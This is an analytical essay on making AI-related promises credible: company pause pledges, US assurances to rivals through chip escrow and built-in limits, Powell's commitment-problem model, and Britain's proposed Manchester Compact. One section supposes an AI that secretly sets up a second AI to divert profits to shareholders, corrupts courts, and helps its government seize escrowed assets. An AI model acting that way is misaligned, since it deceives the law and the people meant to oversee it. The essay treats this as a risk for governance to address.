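Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself at all, and argues for taking power away from Amodei instead of trusting him to set the pace. Such distrust can make a pledge weaker as well as less welcome, because a company faces a smaller audience cost for breaking a promise that few people believed. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February, which gives skeptics a recent reason to expect that it will happen again.

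Others doubt that the promised restraint is large enough to matter. Häggström compares the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and extremely capable AI. A 14-day wait for each would add 84 days. The 90-day wait in the proposed law would add almost a year and a half, if the waits did not overlap with work the company would have done anyway.

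The case for joint action is that it can change how much each company gains by cheating. In the invented example, a secret breach was worth $400 million if rivals were waiting and $800 million if one had gone ahead, against an expected penalty of $600 million. A developer that cannot check on its rivals will keep a joint pledge only if it thinks there is less than a 50 percent chance that one of them has cheated. If evaluators in every lab raised the chance of detecting a breach to 75 percent, the developer would keep its pledge until it thought that chance was about 88 percent. The evaluators would also give it less reason to suspect its rivals.

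That requires evaluators at every major lab, with similar access and a way to compare their findings. Anthropic's arrangement shows that a company can let outsiders in without obvious commercial harm, but Anthropic can't learn from it whether OpenAI or Google DeepMind is waiting too.

An agreement among American companies would also leave Chinese developers free to continue. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, or those states will overtake them. He estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic's six-week delay alone is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

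## Promises between states about powerful AI

Limits that bind both American and Chinese developers would probably require a promise between their governments, which also have reason to fear each other. A state that expects a rival to gain overwhelming power from AI may be tempted to attack while it still can. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

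The fear is that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, which would let it get its way in every area of power and keep that position indefinitely. Nobody knows whether AI can do this, since the leading country would have to be safe from unacceptable retaliation, including nuclear retaliation. But a rival may act on the fear alone, and it may not distinguish a company's technology from that of the company's government. When a Google DeepMind program mastered the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated it as a sign of American state power.

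In the paper, restraint means deciding not to threaten a rival's survival even after gaining the power to do so. The argument for restraint is based on self-interest, because a war with a rival of nearly equal strength would be extremely damaging to the United States even if it won. At times during the Cold War, the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

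### Why rivals would doubt the promise

The power shift problem is that the gain from breaking a promise may outgrow any penalty. Suppose the United States agreed to forfeit $1 trillion, about 3 percent of its annual economic output, if it broke its word. If AI made the economy ten times larger, the same sum would be about 0.3 percent. Other penalties would shrink too, because states usually punish each other by withholding future cooperation, which a dominant country might not need.

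The type shift problem is that leaders and their aims change. Even a cautious president may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. No official has ever held that much power, so a long record of moderation is weak evidence of how someone would use it.

### Why some costs reassure a rival and others don't

Patell and Guest compare the four kinds of costly signal in a simple model:

1. The United States has either a restrained government or an aggressive one, and the rival doesn't know which.
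2. The government takes on a cost to show restraint.
3. The rival either starts a war at once or waits.
4. If the rival waits, the United States gains overwhelming power and decides whether to use it against the rival.

This is the paper's hardest case, because the rival is certain that the United States will gain that power. To put invented numbers on it, suppose a war would cost each side $3 trillion. Using its power against the rival would be worth $10 trillion to an aggressive government and nothing to a restrained one. If the government has taken on a cost of $12 trillion, an aggressive one faces these results:

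| Kind of cost | If it keeps its promise | If it breaks its promise | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | −$12 trillion | −$2 trillion | Break it |
| Installment | −$12 trillion | −$2 trillion | Break it |
| Tying hands | $0 | −$2 trillion | Keep it |
| Reducible | $0 | −$2 trillion | Keep it |

The government bears sunk and installment costs whether or not it keeps its promise, so breaking the promise always leaves an aggressive government $10 trillion better off. A very high cost of either kind would discourage restrained governments before it discouraged aggressive ones from pretending to be restrained. A restrained government would pay up to $3 trillion, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive one would pay up to $13 trillion, because peace spares it the war and also gives it a chance at dominance.

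Tying hands and reducible costs work if the penalty for breaking a promise is at least as large as the gain from breaking it. They make both kinds of government behave the same way, so the rival doesn't need to know which kind it faces, and usually won't find out. In practice, tying hands depends mostly on public disapproval, and no government can arrange for enough disapproval to equal a $10 trillion penalty. A government can choose the size of a reducible cost, so the paper considers reducible costs more promising.

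Patell and Guest also calculate how much risk a rival would tolerate. If a war now would cost the rival $3 trillion and being at the mercy of the United States would cost it $30 trillion, it will attack once it thinks the chance of ending up at the United States' mercy is above 10 percent (3 ÷ 30). They apply this limit to the chance that a restrained government turns aggressive. That chance matters most when the penalty is too small. A penalty large enough to deter an aggressive government will also deter a restrained one that later turns aggressive, unless its new leaders value dominance more than anyone had allowed for.

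### Chips in escrow

The paper's main example of a reducible cost is an escrow, in which an independent third party holds assets that the United States would lose if it broke its promise. Returning the assets on a fixed date would achieve little, because an aggressive government could wait until then and attack afterward.

One solution is to choose an asset that the United States can keep using while it stays in escrow forever. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and run them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But chips lose value as better ones appear, so the United States would have to keep adding new ones. Alternatively, the third party could return the assets a set number of years after American AI reached a certain level, which would give rivals time to catch up.

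In the invented example, the United States places $12 trillion of assets in escrow. An aggressive government would gain $10 trillion by breaking its promise but lose the $12 trillion, so it keeps its word. If AI turns out to be more powerful than expected and the gain doubles to $20 trillion, the same government would come out $8 trillion ahead by breaking its promise. To remove that net gain, the deposit would have to grow to at least $20 trillion, about two-thirds of what the American economy produces in a year.

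An aggressive government with powerful AI might also take its deposit back by force, so the deposit has to be larger still:

| Chance of taking the deposit back | Smallest deposit if the gain is $10 trillion | Smallest deposit if the gain is $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10 trillion | $20 trillion |
| 25 percent | $13.3 trillion | $26.7 trillion |
| 50 percent | $20 trillion | $40 trillion |

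The host can reduce that chance by destroying the assets as soon as it notices an attack on the rival, so the United States would have to strike both at once. The deposit could also grow with the American economy, or include things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. Patell and Guest concede that the United States is very unlikely to agree to this today, and they aren't sure it should.

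### Taking the option away

A penalty for breaking a promise must grow with the gain from breaking it. Measures that make a government unable to break its promise, which the paper calls foreclosure guarantees, work however large the gain becomes.

The United States could build AI that lacks dangerous abilities, such as the ability to design new superweapons. But an AI that is good at research in general might produce inventions that the military could turn into weapons. Developers could instead train AI to refuse orders to violate another country's sovereignty, but users regularly find ways to make models do what their developers have forbidden.

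A model that refuses such orders might still help build a successor that obeys them. Developers could try to make every model pass its refusal on to the next. That would be very difficult, and it would make it harder for people to correct a model whose goals turned out to be wrong.

Weapons could have built-in limits. An "active shield" is a weapon that can fire only after its owner has been attacked. The owner might fake an attack to unlock it, or an enemy might hide a real one to keep it locked. A missile that disables itself when it enters a rival's airspace is easier to design, because it only has to detect its location.

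Patell and Guest also consider automatic degradation, a penalty that takes effect without anyone deciding to impose it. For example, if sensors detected an American first strike, they could cut the power to important American military data centers. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, but Russia and China refused to recognize them. A penalty is therefore not fully automatic if other governments have to carry it out.

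Some of the paper's other proposals need no new technology. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how its models should behave. It could also give Congress more control over the use of force, so that more people could object before an attack.

The wording of such a law would matter as much as it does in an alliance treaty. A 2014 bill would have required the president to consult Congress about a "significant armed conflict", defined as a combat operation involving members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An AI-enabled first strike might fall outside that definition because it could involve no soldiers and end within hours. For covert action, the president can sometimes inform only eight members of Congress, or delay informing the intelligence committees. These measures would leave an aggressive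 president many ways to act, and the paper recommends combining several measures because each is weak alone.

### What a rival would have to verify

A foreclosure guarantee reassures a rival only if the rival can check it. The rival would need good evidence that the AI systems it knows about cannot or will not threaten it, and that no other powerful systems exist.

Tests can miss a model's dangerous abilities. The United States would also hesitate to let a rival examine its best models closely, because the rival might learn how to build them. Even a satisfactory inspection could soon be out of date, since anyone with a model's weights can cheaply undo its training to refuse harmful requests. The rival would therefore need continuing proof that nobody had changed the model.

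To check for hidden systems, inspectors would have to account for large amounts of computing power across the United States and rule out secret data centers. They could never be completely sure, but they may not have to be. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the United States has a hidden system and would use it against the rival. That is above the 10 percent limit in the invented example. Inspectors who would find such a system 80 percent of the time then search and find nothing. The chance that one exists falls to

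0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 5 percent,

and the rival can wait. If the inspectors would find only half of such systems, the chance would fall to 11 percent, which is not quite enough.

### How much reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest use a similar argument to answer the claim that no promise about powerful AI could be believed. A real rival would be less certain than the one in their hardest case. It might doubt that AI can provide a decisive advantage, that the United States will gain it, or that the United States would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The promise only has to bring the overall danger below the level at which the rival would go to war. It may not have to last forever if the rival expects to catch up.

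For example, suppose the rival thinks there is a 50 percent chance that such an advantage is possible. If it is, the rival sees a 40 percent chance that the United States will get it, and a 40 percent chance that the United States would then use it. The overall danger is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 8 percent, so the rival would not attack even without a promise.

Faster progress in AI would weaken this reply. If the first two chances rose to 80 and 75 percent, the danger would be 24 percent. To bring it back to 10 percent, the United States would have to lower the rival's estimate of the chance that America would misuse its power from 40 percent to less than 17. News such as METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before could raise the first two chances in this way. The United States would therefore do better to start building trust while its rivals still have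 doubts about the technology.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a more pessimistic argument, which applies even when neither side is uncertain about anything. Suppose two states share benefits worth 100 a year, and a war between them would permanently destroy a fifth of those benefits. At first, each has an even chance of winning and taking everything that is left, so each can expect 0.5 × 80, or 40 a year, from a war. Then one state, in this case the United States, grows stronger:

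| American chance of winning after the shift | What the United States could expect from a later war | Most it would leave the rival in peace | What the rival can expect from a war now | The rival's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | 48 | 52 | 40 | Wait |
| 90 percent | 72 | 28 | 40 | Attack now |

With the larger shift, both would be better off if the United States promised to leave the rival more than 40 a year. But once the United States could get 72 by fighting, it would not settle for less than 72, which would leave the rival only 28, and the rival knows this in advance. In Powell's general result, war follows when

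the rise in what the growing state can secure by force > what the two states together save by not fighting.

In the example, war would destroy 20 a year, which is what the states save by staying at peace. The larger shift raises what the United States can secure by 32, and the smaller one raises it by only 8. (The example assumes that both states care enough about the distant future that the first year makes little difference.)

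If Powell is right, better information about American intentions may not prevent a war and can make one more likely. In the 1930s, Britain made concessions to Germany partly because it was unsure what Hitler wanted. As British leaders grew more certain of his aims, they became less willing to accommodate him. Diplomacy alone is therefore a weak basis for a promise about AI. Leeds's evidence that changes in power predict broken alliances also supports Powell's concern.

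But Powell's states have no way to bind themselves, which is the problem an escrow is meant to solve. In the example, if the United States promised to leave the rival 40 a year, it would keep 60, which is 12 less than it could get by fighting. It would do better to keep the promise if breaking it meant losing a deposit worth more than 12. Slower AI progress would also help, because it would give the United States more time to offer concessions along the way and the rival more time to catch up. The waits that Amodei has proposed for frontier labs might therefore reassure other governments, provided that those governments' own developers didn't use the time to move so far ahead that they created the same problem in reverse.

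### AI that breaks the law for its owner

Powerful AI could also make promises harder to enforce. States and companies have so far acted through people, some of whom refuse illegal orders or report them. An AI that will break the law for its owner may do neither, which makes a promise signed today less valuable.

Suppose two AI companies are considering an agreement to share their future profits if both take certain safety precautions. One company's AI, which will do anything to enrich the shareholders, could secretly set up a second AI that earns money and sends it directly to them. The money would never pass through the company, so the other company couldn't claim its share. The AI might also corrupt the court that hears the dispute. If the other company expects this, it has little reason to sign, and both may keep racing.

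A government's AI could do much the same to a treaty. It could carry out untraceable cyberattacks or help the government take its deposit back from escrow. In the earlier table, raising the chance of recovery from zero to 50 percent doubled the deposit needed to keep an aggressive government to its promise.

One remedy is for both sides to agree that their AI systems will obey the law, and to let inspectors confirm it. The systems would then refuse to help either side cheat. This would make promises more credible if it worked, but like other foreclosure guarantees, it depends on models refusing reliably, which developers cannot yet ensure. A government could also change its own laws to permit the cheating, so a treaty would have to state which rules the systems must follow and who interprets them.

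### The proposed Manchester Compact

On November 30, 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI safety, called the Manchester Compact. He hopes to conclude it while Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027. Its core principle, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". Burnham wants governments to agree on four guardrails:

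| Guardrail | What outsiders could check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | Whether a model follows instructions and stops when told to | How it behaves when nobody is testing it |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Whether a known incident was reported, and when | Incidents that no outsider noticed |
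| Independent experts can check how developers manage risks | Whether experts were allowed in | Models and records the developer didn't show them |
| AI is a force for good, useful to science and medicine and out of the hands of bad actors | Whether public models refuse dangerous requests | Stolen models, and misuse by people with private access |

So far these are aims, and no government has promised to do anything specific about them. "A force for good" is too vague to check, but inspectors could check the second and third aims fairly well if the compact set a deadline for reporting incidents and listed what experts may see.

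The guardrail about human control is the most important and the hardest to verify. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) told Burnham there are "no known methods" for making sure a model always behaves as its developers want. A government can't prove to others that its models are under control if their developers aren't sure themselves. It could still promise things others can observe, such as having a person approve each large training run or keeping a tested way to shut a model down.

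Better control alone would not address the fear that Patell and Guest describe, because an aggressive government would welcome an AI that always obeyed it. But building an AI that refuses to attack other countries also requires reliable control, so progress on Burnham's first guardrail might eventually make such a promise possible.

The compact should be easier to keep than a promise not to seek dominance, because governments have their own reasons to want AI that people can control. They would mainly be tempted to skip precautions to move faster. As with companies, that temptation grows when a rival seems ahead.

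Britain's AISI cannot force companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). The government intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Waiting avoids burdening British companies with rules that others don't follow. But a law that gave AISI a right to inspect models would show other governments that Britain is ready to accept the checks it asks of them.

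Burnham's announcement includes no penalty for a government that breaks the compact. G20 agreements aren't legally binding, so a breach would mostly lead to embarrassment and some loss of trust. Even the loss of trust may have little effect, since in the survey about military buildups by China and Japan, a broken promise made no clear difference to people's willingness to work with either government.

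Suppose a government would gain $50 billion by letting its developers skip the agreed checks, and would lose $10 billion from the embarrassment if it were caught. Even perfect inspections would not deter it. If members also agreed to withhold advanced chips worth $100 billion to the offender, a 60 percent chance of detection would be enough, because the expected loss from the chips alone would be $60 billion. This penalty would work much better against countries that import their chips than against the United States, whose companies design most of them and lead in AI. Britain could stop sharing AISI's expertise with a country that broke the agreement, but a leading AI power would lose little, and later breaches would be harder to notice.

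The compact will also need the support of both the United States and China, according to Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026). It isn't clear that either country wants it. In September, the G20 backed an American push against creating new AI regulators (TechRepublic, *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators*). All 20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed the resulting Carolina Principles, which favor existing rules for each industry over laws written for AI (Nair, *G20 Endorses US Deregulatory AI Framework in Carolina Principles*, 2026). The four guardrails don't necessarily contradict those principles, since an existing agency could receive incident reports or send inspectors. But a government that dislikes the compact can cite the principles as a reason to keep it vague.

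The United States and China have sent mixed signals. They held their first AI dialogue in September even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, 2026). They then agreed to create a channel for handling AI-related incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Within days, Trump had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Both governments can benefit from warning each other about an accident even without trusting each other's promises, so reporting incidents is probably the easiest part of the compact to agree on.

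Agreements on more than that will need better verification. In *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*, tomsmilton urges Britain to develop the technology for it, partly to gain diplomatic influence. Britain could do this without controlling the leading labs or the supply of chips. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. To make compliance with the compact verifiable, those standards would have to specify which models they cover, what inspectors may see and how quickly a government must let them in.
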